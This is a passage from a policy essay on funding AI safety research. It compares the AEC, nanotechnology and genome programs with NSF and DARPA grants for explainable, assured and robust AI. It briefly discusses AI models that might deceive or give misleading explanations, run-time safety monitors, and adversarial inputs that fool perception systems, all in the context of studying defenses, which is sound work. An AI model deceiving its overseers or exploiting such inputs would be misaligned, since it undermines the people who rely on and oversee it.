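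The hearings are also mixed evidence about bundling. Researchers used AEC money and facilities to find the problems, and Ford and Kendall relied heavily on AEC documents and conversations with AEC scientists. So the program produced unwelcome knowledge. It failed mostly afterward, when officials with a stake in the technology controlled which experiments continued and what the reports could include. Any research funder could exercise that control, but the pressure to settle the matter before licenses fell behind schedule was peculiar to a regulator. An office that funds AI research has no licenses to delay, though it may have partners waiting to put a system into service.

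### What changed after the AEC split

The first separation came inside the AEC in May 1973, when its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took light-water safety research away from Shaw's division. Herbert Kouts, a former chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, became director of the research. Shaw resigned within weeks at Ray's request. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee had proposed the same separation a year earlier, but senior members of the Joint Committee and the AEC's chairman at the time had defended Shaw.

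In October 1974 Congress passed the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, which split up the Atomic Energy Commission. Most of the commission's development work went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Its regulatory work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The law also gave the NRC its own research office. Under *42 USC 5845*, the office's director recommends the research that the NRC needs for licensing and regulation.

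The U.S. Code requires other federal agencies to supply the research services that the NRC requests, in return for payment, and to give it physical access to their facilities. This addresses the usual objection that a separate safety body loses access to the technology, because the NRC could set its own research questions and have them answered at the promoters' laboratories. Legislators could write similar rights to computing power or models into a separate budget for AI safety.

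Funding for safety research grew after the split. In fiscal 1986 the NRC's research program had about $108 million, more than half of what the Department of Energy was spending on civilian nuclear research and development. The National Academies, which advises the US government on science, says the NRC by then sponsored most federally funded research on nuclear safety. The AEC had spent $23 million a year on light-water safety. Prices nearly tripled between 1970 and 1986, so the NRC's research budget was about two-thirds larger in real terms, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because they may not cover quite the same work. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 also made safety a much more pressing subject, so the growth can't all be attributed to the split.

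LOFT finally ran under the new arrangement. Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* reports thirty-eight accident tests between 1978 and 1985, including a simulation of Three Mile Island. In the last test, operators deliberately melted the reactor's test fuel, which was close to what the AEC had originally planned.

But the tests came very late. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran one of them, Time reported critics' complaint that atomic power had gone twenty-seven years without a real test of core cooling. By then, companies had built dozens of large reactors. A separate budget also had conflicts, since LOFT was the largest item in it. An early-1980s review for the NRC recommended funding the tests through fiscal 1982 and then closing the facility.

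The split also did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened less than five years after the 1974 law. Rofer argues that Shaw's decisions left gaps in knowledge, and that more research might have helped engineers prevent both that accident and the one at Fukushima in 2011. This is possible but hard to show. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Research on large pipe breaks would have had little direct bearing on that mistake. Rofer also overstates the case by saying that the NRC has no funding for safety research and that Shaw shut down research on loss of coolant. That research continued, though it was slow and short of money.

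### Nanotechnology and the meaning of risk research

The National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2001 to speed up the discovery, development and use of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. Such materials can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, and some are small enough to enter cells, so the initiative included research on their risks from early on. It coordinated twenty-five federal agencies but had no money of its own and could not tell them what to fund. Each agency reported its spending by category, and officials added up the results.

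For 2006, federal agencies reported $37.7 million for research on environmental, health and safety risks, or 3% of a total of $1.3 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checked the figure. For *Nanotechnology* (2008), its auditors examined all 119 projects listed by the five agencies that accounted for 96% of the reported money. They read abstracts and grant applications, and judged each project separately to reduce bias. When they doubted that a project counted as risk research, they discussed it with the agency and sometimes changed their minds.

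They concluded that 22 of the 119 projects were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. The NSF and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health had spent about $7 million on these 22. Many used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or to detect chemical and biological hazards, which is useful but is an application of the technology. An AI funder would make the same mistake if it counted a system that predicts floods as research on the risks of AI. Without the 22 projects, the share for risk research falls from 3% to about 2.4%.

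Agency officials told the auditors that they had put the projects under risk because no other heading fitted better. They also had no guidance on how to divide the cost of a project with several purposes, so the errors could happen without dishonesty. The people who counted the grants afterward, not the applicants, applied the new label. There were also errors in the other direction, because the total left out studies that some agencies had funded mainly for another purpose but that provided information about risks.

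GAO recommended better guidance on what to report. The White House science office, which oversaw the initiative, generally agreed with the findings and said it would review how agencies followed the existing guidance. It never issued new guidance, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) reexamined the spending on risk research. Agencies now reported about $90 million for 2010, or roughly 5% of all nanotechnology funding. For 18% of the projects reviewed, it was unclear whether the main subject was risk. The 2006 figure was 22 out of 119, also 18%. The two results are not quite comparable, because an unclear project may still be about risk, and GAO covered seven agencies the second time. Still, by 2010 the initiative had given risk research its own category, defined as work "primarily directed at" understanding and managing such risks.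 The clearer category does not seem to have helped much without instructions on how to use it.

Funding for risk research probably did grow. Even if every unclear project was about something else, and these projects cost as much as the others, risk research would still have received about $74 million in 2010, compared with $31 million in 2006 after the same kind of correction. GAO also found that the agencies worked together well. Most of the outside researchers, companies and others who answered its questionnaire thought the initiative's 2011 strategy for risk research was somewhat or very effective.

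But the strategy had no targets and no estimate of what the necessary research would cost. GAO recommended adding both in 2012. Four years later an official confirmed that the initiative still had only general plans and a breakdown of spending by agency, and GAO closed these recommendations too. Without targets or a cost estimate, nobody could judge whether $90 million was enough to study the risks.

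Almost all of this applies to AI, because it concerns how research grants are classified, not regulation. The reported share of risk research grew inside a promotional program, which counts against the view that such programs always underfund it. But the officials who reported the share had little reason to make it more accurate, since the kind of corrections GAO wanted would mostly have made their program look worse. They did not comply with either audit, and neither was binding.

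### The genome set-aside

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, protected its funding for social questions by reserving a fixed share of its budget (3–5%). James Watson, the first head of the genome office at the National Institutes of Health, announced in 1988 that part of the budget would go to studying the ethical, legal and social implications of the research. The project's planners expected it to cost about $3 billion over fifteen years, so that share would come to $90–150 million. Scholars in law and ethics had rarely received public money on that scale.

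The fixed share had a clear advantage over the nanotechnology arrangement because nobody had to argue for ethics money again each year. Scholars used the money to study genetic privacy, patients' consent, the accuracy of genetic tests, and discrimination by employers and insurers. A working group that advised the program helped write recommendations on health insurance in 1995. In 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Many other people had campaigned for that law, so it's hard to say how much the fixed share contributed to it.

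Critics complained that the research had no way to influence decisions. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations called for an independent body to review genetic policy, since a grants program was poorly placed to make policy. Scholars chose their own questions and published the results in journals. The working group could advise the genome office, but legislators and other agencies made the main decisions about insurance, employment and medical testing, and they did not have to read the research or respond to it.

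The lesson about money applies to AI better than the lesson about influence. A set-aside can guarantee funding for safety research, whatever the officials who run the main program think of it. But the genome scholars mostly studied how society should use a technology, and their conclusions needed a law or a policy to take effect. In AI, that would be a bigger obstacle for findings that a system should not be used than for methods that engineers can adopt directly. The AEC's safety scientists, by contrast, worked for an organization that could act on their results, but Shaw's division stood between them and its regulators.

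### Offshore drilling and the case against splitting

Political scientist Christopher Carrigan's study of regulators with competing missions is the main reason to be cautious about the AEC story. Its central case is the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the Interior Department broke up the service and gave each of its three jobs to a new agency.

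Carrigan doubts that the combination explains the failure. The staff who collected revenue worked largely apart from those who oversaw drilling, so a conflict between the two jobs could not easily have caused lax inspections. The agency did favor oil production, but presidents and members of Congress had wanted more production for years, and a separate safety agency would have answered to the same politicians. Splitting an agency can also cause problems when its parts need each other's information. The staff who lease seabed and those who inspect the wells on it need to know about the same geology, equipment and companies.

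The point about politicians applies to research funding and to the AEC. Shaw cut light-water research partly because the Joint Committee demanded progress on the breeder, and the committee might have directly cut the budget of a separate safety office under it. The point about shared information applies less well to research. Researchers studying deception in AI models need less daily contact with the promoters of AI than drilling inspectors need with the leasing office. The NRC's right to use other agencies' laboratories suggests that a law can preserve some of that contact.

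The record of the AEC's regulators also gives Carrigan some support. Walker rejects the idea that the regulators simply did what industry wanted. They kept reactors out of big cities, opposed a plant near an earthquake fault in California and demanded stricter inspection of reactor vessels, despite protests from companies the AEC was supposed to encourage. Walker also thinks the critics had a point, because the double mission inclined the AEC to sympathize with industry. It kept an alarming accident study from the public and was slow to act on environmental damage. But the regulators had their own staff and director, who reported to the commissioners. Safety researchers had no such protection until 1973, because the official who set their budget and reviewed their reports was also in charge of building the breeder.

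## What has the NSF funded as safe or trustworthy AI?

The NSF is less exposed to this problem than the AEC was. It doesn't build the technology it promotes, and outside scientists review most of the proposals it receives. But it does promote AI. According to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, an overview of its AI funding, the agency spends over $700 million a year on AI, partly for "U.S. global leadership and economic competitiveness". According to *AI Impacts*, an NSF fact sheet, the agency provides roughly 25% of federal support for AI research at American colleges and universities. An American professor who wants public money for safety research is therefore quite likely to ask the NSF for it.

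### How the NSF chooses projects

An NSF program officer sends each proposal to outside experts, traditionally three to ten. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an NSF solicitation for safety research, explains the two criteria that reviewers apply to every proposal. A proposal needs both intellectual merit, which is the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which are the potential to benefit society. The program officer considers the reviews and recommends a decision to a division director.

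Neither criterion mentions AI safety or AI promotion, but reviewers can count either safety or promotion as a broader impact. The NSF's examples of broader impacts include people's well-being, but also national security, partnerships with industry and economic competitiveness. In the earlier example with five proposals, officials gave mission benefit a fixed weight of 0.7. NSF reviewers have no fixed weights, so a proposal to detect deception in AI models could do well with one panel and badly with another.

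Program staff may use a solicitation to add criteria and exclude whole kinds of work. Under a broad call, such as the core programs of the NSF's computing directorate, a safety proposal competes with proposals from the rest of the field. It has a better chance of being funded when staff write a separate solicitation for safety.

That is becoming less likely. The NSF plans to cut its solicitations from more than 200 to 100 or fewer, according to Eos' *After restructuring, NSF wants to hire more staff but reduce solicitations*. An NSF manager argued that applicants would then waste less time working out "which of our pigeonholes they fit into". This is fair, and a broad call may suit an unusual safety project that no specialized call would cover. The NSF also has fewer people to run separate competitions. Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*,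 reports that staffing had fallen to 65% of its February 2025 level.

The agency has also loosened its review rules. In a December 2025 staff memo, *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, its leaders lowered the usual minimum from three reviews to two. A staff member may write one of them if outside reviewers are hard to find, and program officers may recommend an award without a panel discussion. The two criteria stayed the same. Because more now depends on the program officer, hiring specialists in the neglected goal, as Biber suggests, would probably have a larger effect at the NSF than before.

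### A hand count of 500 grants

The NSF doesn't publish a total for safety research or trustworthy AI. *Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists, tries to estimate one for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The Federation's analysts searched the grants of the computing directorate, the NSF's main funder of AI research, for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, sorted the 500 by hand after reading their titles and abstracts, and set aside the many that weren't about AI.

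An estimated 10–15% of the NSF's AI funding each year went to projects mainly about trustworthy AI. Robustness and safety, counted as one category, got about 6%, while interpretability and fairness got about 2% each. Privacy's share rose from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. The total is about 18% if it includes projects with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim. Most of the rest paid for making AI more capable or applying it in other fields.

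The analysts found no upward or downward trend in the overall share, although the national AI research plans of 2016 and 2019 both treated trustworthiness as a crucial objective. This suggests that official emphasis did little to change which proposals won, but the sample was too small to be sure. Even if all 100 abstracts in a year had been about AI, a true share of 12% could easily have appeared as anything from about 6% to 18%. Many of the abstracts were not about AI, so the real margin was wider. The reported category shares also don't quite fit a flat total. If privacy grew by five points or more while the other three categories together stayed at about 10%, the total should have risen from about 11% to about 16%.

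The study has other limits, most of which the analysts acknowledge. They covered only one directorate and relied on abstracts, which took a lot of judgment to sort. The data also stop in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so we can learn almost nothing from them about research on the systems most people now have in mind when they worry about AI safety. Safety research in the narrow sense presumably received well under 10–15%, since that figure includes privacy and fairness, and the robustness category would include an obstacle detector that works in fog.

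The *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter of NSF's fiscal 2026 budget request lists $342 million for AI in the computing directorate in 2024. If the Federation's shares still held that year, trustworthy AI received about $34–51 million and interpretability about $7 million.

The same document can't replace the Federation's study with a newer estimate, because it divides AI spending by directorate instead of topic. It does show where the agency wanted the money to go:

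| NSF directorate | AI funding, 2024 plan | AI funding, 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $342 million | $285 million |
| Biology | $20 million | $50 million |
| Geosciences | $2 million | $24 million |
| All of the NSF | $636 million | $655 million |

The request would have cut AI funding for computing by 17% and given more to sciences that mostly use AI as a tool. That would probably have hurt safety research, because computer scientists do most of it. The agency mentioned "explainability and robustness" once, in a list of about a dozen research areas it would support.

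The Federation of American Scientists recommended more solicitations devoted to trustworthy AI. It also suggested that every applicant for AI funding explain how the project contributes to trustworthiness, and that reviewers favor good explanations. The second approach would reach more researchers than separate solicitations, at little cost, but it would often reward them for how well they wrote the explanation.

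### A solicitation only for safety

The NSF had already issued one solicitation devoted to safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it opened in February 2023 and ran with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The planned budget was $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The donors could watch the review process and read anonymous reviews, but the NSF chose the projects.

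A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car. The NSF wanted evidence of end-to-end safety, meaning the safety of the whole system and not only of the part that learns. A drone's camera software might recognize 99% of obstacles, for example, and the drone could still crash if its flight controller reacted badly to the other 1%. Applicants had to do four things:

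1. Explain in plain English what safety means for the whole system.
2. List the conditions under which it should hold, such as the weather or the behavior of other drivers.
3. Provide a method for establishing how safe the system is under those conditions.
4. Check the method through simulations, prototypes and tests on real systems.

Proposals for the larger grants, worth between $800,001 and $1.5 million, had to include experiments on an actual system, or staff would return them unread. The NSF would accept rigorous experiments as well as mathematical proof, provided that the tests were realistic and suitably pessimistic. It didn't demand a guarantee for every possible input, which it thought might be impossible.

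The NSF also excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly as a side effect of better performance on ordinary measures, such as accuracy. This guarded well against relabeling. Proposal E in the earlier example, which presented higher accuracy as reliability, would have been ineligible however persuasive it was. The NSF also ruled out research on defending systems against attackers, perhaps because it has other programs for computer security. That rule would have excluded proposal B, a useful safety project.

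Proposal D, on whether a class of systems should be deployed at all, would also have been a poor fit. The NSF would count the program as a success if developers could explain, with evidence, why their systems "can be deployed safely in unpredictable environments". A researcher could have discovered that a system was too dangerous to use, but the NSF was asking for safe designs. Even when safety research has a separate budget, as it did here, officials have to decide what kind of safety research to fund.

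### What the safety program paid for

In its first round, in 2023, the NSF made 11 awards worth $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. The summaries that the NSF published fall into four groups, although several projects could go in more than one:

| Research question | Awards | Lead institutions |
|---|---|---|
| How can a system notice unfamiliar or dangerous conditions and respond safely? | 4 | Wisconsin; Princeton; Illinois with South Carolina; Pennsylvania with Berkeley |
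| How can engineers find failures, or rule them out, before a system goes into use? | 3 | Virginia; Nebraska with Augusta; Virginia Tech with Berkeley |
| How can a system learn by trial and error without breaking safety limits? | 2 | Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| How can developers keep generative AI to its intended behavior? | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |

The University of Virginia's project is typical of the second group. Its researchers set out to find rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software to prevent those failures from recurring. In the first group, the Illinois team is designing a system that, as Tucker describes it, switches between two controllers, a high-performance one that learns and a more dependable one that offers stronger assurance.

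All eleven projects count as safety research under the narrow definition because reducing harm is a main aim of each. Grants for trustworthy AI typically meet that definition much less often. However, only two of the eleven projects are mainly about generative AI, and none of the summaries mentions models that deceive people or hide their goals. Under Silva's definition, which requires safety research to concern highly capable systems, most of this program would not count either.

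The NSF's demand for rigorous evidence is a likely reason. It kept out vague promises, but it also favored problems that researchers already knew how to state precisely. Most of the program's researchers came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves correctly), or the engineering of systems that combine software with machinery. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu et al., 2025) describes this background and the difficulty of extending the work to chatbots. Engineers can define safety for a small drone as never hitting the ceiling, then try to prove that it never will. Nobody has a comparable definition for everything a chatbot might say, and the mathematical limits that researchers can prove for large language models tend to be weak.

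The second round moved somewhat closer to current AI. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports an $800,000 award to two Illinois professors for monitoring, improving and certifying the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* announces $400,000 for a more traditional project that applies control theory and formal methods to autonomous machines.

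The abstract of the Georgia Tech award, reproduced in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats almost word for word the solicitation's explanation of why testing a system on a fixed set of examples gives only limited assurance. Applicants often borrow a funder's language, and this project is plainly about safety. But the repetition shows how hard it is to tell from an abstract whether a solicitation changed a researcher's plans, and the Federation relied mainly on abstracts for its evidence.

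It is too early for a full account of the program's results. The Georgia Tech grant runs until September 2027, and the larger first-round grants could last four years. Researchers have 120 days after a grant ends to submit a final report and a summary for the public. They must also credit the NSF and its partners in their papers, so it should be possible to count the papers later, but that count would not measure how much safer the research made people.

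One early product was a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, which doubled as the program's annual meeting. The organizers invited researchers on language models and machine-learning theory to broaden the program's scope. Alur and colleagues used the resulting report to argue for more public funding. They wrote that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, so it is an especially worthwhile subject for universities with government grants. Although they already had a separate safety budget, they also mentioned adoption in their case for more, describing the public's lack of trust as a "daunting obstacle" to using AI in high-stakes settings.

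The program offered money only for fiscal 2023 and 2024, so it seems to have ended on schedule rather than been cancelled. The NSF has since archived the solicitation and now features no successor. The only direct comparison is with the fifteen AI funding opportunities the agency highlighted in late 2026, none of which has safety as its stated subject. The closest is a program for "reliable, resilient" systems that combine computing with physical machinery.

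The NSF has also funded safety-related work outside the safety program. It gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Interpretability research depends on this kind of access, which university researchers did not have to the most advanced models at the time. The grant was nearly as large as the safety program's planned annual budget. This supports the argument that a large general budget can buy access and equipment that a small safety fund would struggle to afford.

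### One institute for trust

The NSF has put much more money into its National AI Research Institutes, each of which brings together several universities around a theme. Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new National AI Research Institutes* puts the total at close to half a billion dollars by 2023, including partners' money. There are now 29 institutes, according to *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes*, a post by Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants. Most work on subjects such as agriculture, education, chemistry or astronomy.

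The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland, is the institute most clearly devoted to trust. The NSF launched it in May 2023 with $20 million, as much as it planned to spend on the entire Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. The grant's abstract, copied in HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, warns of harm to communities that have no part in developing AI. It also warns that a lack of trustworthiness "will result in slower adoption" of the technology.

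TRAILS passes some of its money on in small grants. TRAILS (2025) announced seven in July of that year, worth just over $750,000 in total. George Washington University's *TRAILS Awards Over $515K for Trustworthy AI Research* (2026) describes five more from August 2026. Their subjects are:

- students' ability to judge AI systems
- the safety of drones that fly themselves
- the ways people show that they trust AI
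- AI policy in local government
- the repair of trust after an AI system fails

Only the drone project is clearly about making an AI system less dangerous. The others are mostly about people and institutions, though some could still prevent harm. For instance, students who can evaluate AI should be harder to mislead. Research on restoring trust is more ambiguous. Regaining people's trust lets them benefit from a better system if engineers have fixed the fault, but exposes them to the same failure again if they haven't. In both cases, restored trust serves a program meant to increase AI use, so a safety funder would want to know whether the project also studies when people should not trust a system.

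In July 2025 the NSF announced another $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, with Capital One and Intel as partners. The themes were mental health, materials discovery, science education, collaboration between people and AI, and drug development. The agency's stated purpose had changed since 2023, when it wanted the institutes to help address AI's risks and potential harms as well as support innovation. The 2025 headline was about securing "American leadership in AI". *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* listed the new institutes among the initiatives in line with the AI Action Plan.

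The 2025 round still included safety. Brown University leads a new institute that, according to Granted AI, studies the safety and adaptability of AI assistants. Capital One is adding $1 million a year for five years. Bundling safety with the promotion of AI may well help here, because an assistant that people use for mental health has to be safe to be useful at all. The researchers will have a practical reason to study how it could harm a vulnerable person, but less reason to study dangers that don't affect whether it works.

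### Terminated grants and a new vocabulary

*NSF's Quietest Earthquake* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the NSF terminated 1,752 grants in spring 2025. Eos reports thousands of terminations over a longer period and mentions the lawsuits that followed. Neither counts AI grants separately, so we can't tell from these totals how much safety research the country lost. TRAILS, at least, was still announcing new projects more than a year after the spring 2025 terminations.

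New rules may pose a more lasting risk to researchers. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) describes a draft that the agency published for comment in July. Senior leaders would review recommendations for funding, and the NSF could reduce, suspend or terminate a grant because of "changes in priorities". The rules would apply to every field, but safety research may be more exposed than most because it is a small part of the NSF's AI spending and has already slipped down its list of stated aims. A researcher planning a four-year study of how AI systems fail could reasonably switch to a subject that any future administration would be willing to fund.

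The NSF's current aims for AI are research breakthroughs, practical use, computing infrastructure, workforce training and partnerships. An earlier list, preserved in VCU's *Artificial Intelligence*, had a separate heading for "Trustworthy and ethical AI". The current list no longer has that heading, though it still includes research on the economic and social effects of widespread AI use. Both lists give the same total of over $700 million a year.

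This doesn't prove that the NSF is funding less safety research. Between 2018 and 2022, government plans stressed trustworthy AI, but its share of the grants didn't clearly rise, so that share may not fall much now that officials mention trustworthy AI less. Researchers choose most of their own topics, and outside reviewers may keep rewarding good safety proposals. Losing a dedicated solicitation is stronger evidence of a change than losing a heading, because the solicitation offered money that only safety projects could win.

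Anyone who repeats the Federation's count will also need new search terms. A September 2026 executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the NSF is rewriting its public material to comply. For example, it now says it has invested in "super intelligence" research since the early 1960s.

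## What came of DARPA's explainable, assured and robust AI programs?

A DARPA program manager chooses a question and then pays teams to answer it, whereas at the NSF researchers propose most of the questions and other scientists judge them. The answer has to be useful to the armed forces, since DARPA's job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), is to develop technologies that maintain and advance the technical superiority of the US military. Safety research at DARPA is therefore nearly always bundled with work to promote AI, and five programs since 2017 show which safety questions still get studied under that arrangement.

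### How DARPA chooses

Program managers have a lot of freedom, but they typically serve less than five years. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, these short terms create urgency to deliver results. A manager looks for a military problem that new research might solve, sometimes pays for small studies to test ideas, and then writes a solicitation. Outside organizations do the research under contract. *The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency, describes projects that usually last four to six years, have well-defined measures of success, and can lose their funding if they perform badly. DARPA often divides a program into phases, each with its own tests.

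The final test of a DARPA program is transition, when a military service, agency or company takes up the result. One likely recipient of DARPA's AI safety research is the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which itself promotes AI. The Defense Department set it up in 2022 to speed up AI adoption. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek calls the office a natural transition partner.

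DARPA spends heavily on AI. By 2024, about 70% of its programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy, and it had invested more than $2 billion in its AI Next campaign since 2018. One budget line, for AI that works with people, rose from $69 million in 2018 to a requested $161 million in 2020, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). Most of this money was not for safety, but the safety programs were part of an agency used to spending on this scale.

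### Explainable AI, 2017–2021

The first of the five programs, Explainable AI (XAI), began in May 2017. Gunning, who managed the program, and Aha, who led its evaluation, describe the plan in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. They wanted AI systems that could explain their decisions, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. The intended users were intelligence analysts, who have to decide which of a system's alerts to pursue, and operators of autonomous vehicles.

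Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The first phase lasted 18 months and the second 30. The Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, helped the teams design experiments that compared four conditions:

- an explainable system with its explanations switched off
- the same system with full explanations
- the same system with partial explanations
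- an ordinary system that could not explain itself

The teams measured users' satisfaction, their understanding of the AI, their task performance, and whether their trust was appropriate. The last measure matters because a program meant to get AI into use could have rewarded teams simply for increasing trust. Under DARPA's definition, an explanation that made an operator doubt a bad system was a success. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes how evaluators also measured the AI's own performance to check whether making a system explainable had made it less capable.

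The results were mixed. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game and predicted each of 14 moves. One group got no explanations. The others saw a map of what the AI was paying attention to, a chart of the rewards it expected, or both. Only the people who saw both understood the AI significantly better than those who saw neither, judging by their written descriptions of how it worked. Predictions were erratic in every group and did not appear to improve with practice.

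The same team got better results when it changed how people used the explanations. It borrowed the after-action review, a US Army routine devised in the 1970s in which people discuss what should have happened, what did happen and why. Participants who reviewed an AI's decisions this way reported an average of 13.2 flaws in its reasoning, compared with 6.3 for those who had the same explanations but no review. The first group also found more of the ten flaws the researchers knew about, and more of its reports were correct.

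In another project, users had to decide which of two drones was better for delivering supplies in the mountains. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) found that explanations given after a decision had only a small effect on people's ability to pick the right drone themselves. It suggests giving explanations before the user chooses.

The clearest benefit came in a study by the research company Charles River Analytics and two universities. Players of a custom StarCraft II game could hand part of the job to an AI helper when they thought it would do well. After seeing explanations, they had a better idea of when the helper would fail and scored higher. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) found no significant improvement without the explanations. They had first tried a more complex game, but nobody without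 an AI background could learn enough about the helper in about an hour.

Before that, the team had made a discovery that matters more for safety. It had trained an AI agent to play the old Atari game Amidar, and the agent seemed clever, turning down a side street just before an enemy reached it. But when the researchers asked how the agent would have acted without the enemy there, their software gave answers that made no sense. After much debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was the agent. When they removed enemies or moved the player to another part of the board, the agent's score plummeted. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations without learning any general rule, so it had no strategy to explain.

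Training on more varied situations helped. In a different game, one learning method coped with 90% of new variants after training on 10,000, while the method used for the Amidar agent coped with 80%. The work is a good example of what defenders of bundling hope for, because researchers working to make AI usable found a reason to distrust agents that looked ready for use.

Later research has been less encouraging about explanations in general. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, found 97 papers from the previous five years that tested explanations on people, so the question had spread beyond DARPA. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) calls the results of such studies often inconsistent, and reports evidence that explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with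 simply showing how confident the AI was. In a study that AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes, popular explanation methods made people more confident when they matched papers to reviewers. DARPA's emphasis on appropriate trust was sensible because such confidence is dangerous unless people are also right more often.

The main software to survive the program is the Explainable AI Toolkit, built by the company Kitware. According to Kitware, DARPA funded the first version through a one-year follow-on. The Pentagon's AI office later included the toolkit in its AI testing program, and Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on this toolkit and a second one. The Explainable AI Toolkit produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. In the 124-person study, maps of this type did not significantly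 improve understanding on their own, though they may help an analyst checking images more than someone watching a game.

XAI brought operator trust into safety research and studied it seriously. It left out the people an AI system might harm, because the explanations were for the system's users. None of these experiments involved an AI that might deliberately give a misleading explanation. Leaving this out was reasonable for game-playing agents in 2017, but it limits how far the results apply to more capable models. XAI's explanations could help an operator decide not to use a drone on a particular mission, but its researchers did not ask whether the armed forces should have that kind of drone.

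### Assured Autonomy and certification

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017, three months after XAI began. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* explains that engineers had long shown a machine was safe by following strict design standards and then testing it, but those standards mostly assumed that a human was in control and that the machine would not keep learning after it entered service. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy Proposers Day Program Brief*, engineers can provide safety assurance for an electronic braking system that a driver operates, but not for one in which a neural network decides when to brake.

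DARPA wanted continual assurance, meaning evidence of safety that starts at the design stage and that engineers update while the machine runs. Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army center for ground vehicles led evaluations of the methods on military and industrial equipment. Boeing's test aircraft included a modified Cessna, according to Inside Defense. The first phase lasted 18 months and ended with demonstrations on air, land and underwater vehicles, and DARPA (2020) reported early signs of progress.

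One team added a run-time monitor to Boeing's system for taxiing an aircraft automatically. The monitor is separate software that watches the learned component and intervenes if the aircraft is about to become unsafe. The team reports on the website Assured Autonomy that it put a simulated defect into the learned component and that the monitor kept the aircraft safe. This test is useful, but it is easier than the problem engineers face in service, because the team chose the defect. A monitor also needs a definition of danger, which is easier to write for an aircraft on a taxiway than for a chatbot.

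*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists what the program produced, including workshops, a set of assurance tools, and a competition in neural network verification. Verification here means proving mathematically that a network's output will stay within certain limits for a range of inputs. The researchers released the tools through CPS-VO, an online research community.

The military aim led to work on certification, a neglected subject that matters just as much for civilian aircraft and cars. It also gave some protection to outsiders, since a vehicle that stays within safe limits is less likely to hit anyone. But the purpose was to remove an obstacle to deployment. In a January 2020 text, copied at the Lifeboat Foundation, DARPA complained that limited trust in learning systems was "impeding their broad deployment and adoption" for critical defense uses. A team that proved its vehicle could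 never be safe enough would have answered the scientific question but failed to serve that purpose.

### GARD and deceptive inputs

An assured vehicle can still fail if somebody tampers with its inputs. DARPA (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car's software that read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, although the alteration would not have fooled a person. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) was DARPA's program on defenses against such inputs. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency's description, at the start of the program, of a field that "now appears increasingly pessimistic" about whether defenses could keep up with attacks.

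DARPA thought researchers had focused too much on individual attacks and tested their defenses too weakly. It therefore paid for theory and defenses that would cover many kinds of attack, and for a common way to test them. One team, led by Intel and Georgia Tech, had a four-year contract that Intel described only as worth millions. For fiscal 2024, GARD's last year, the Pentagon requested $10 million for this one narrow safety question, as much as the NSF and its partners planned to spend each year on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

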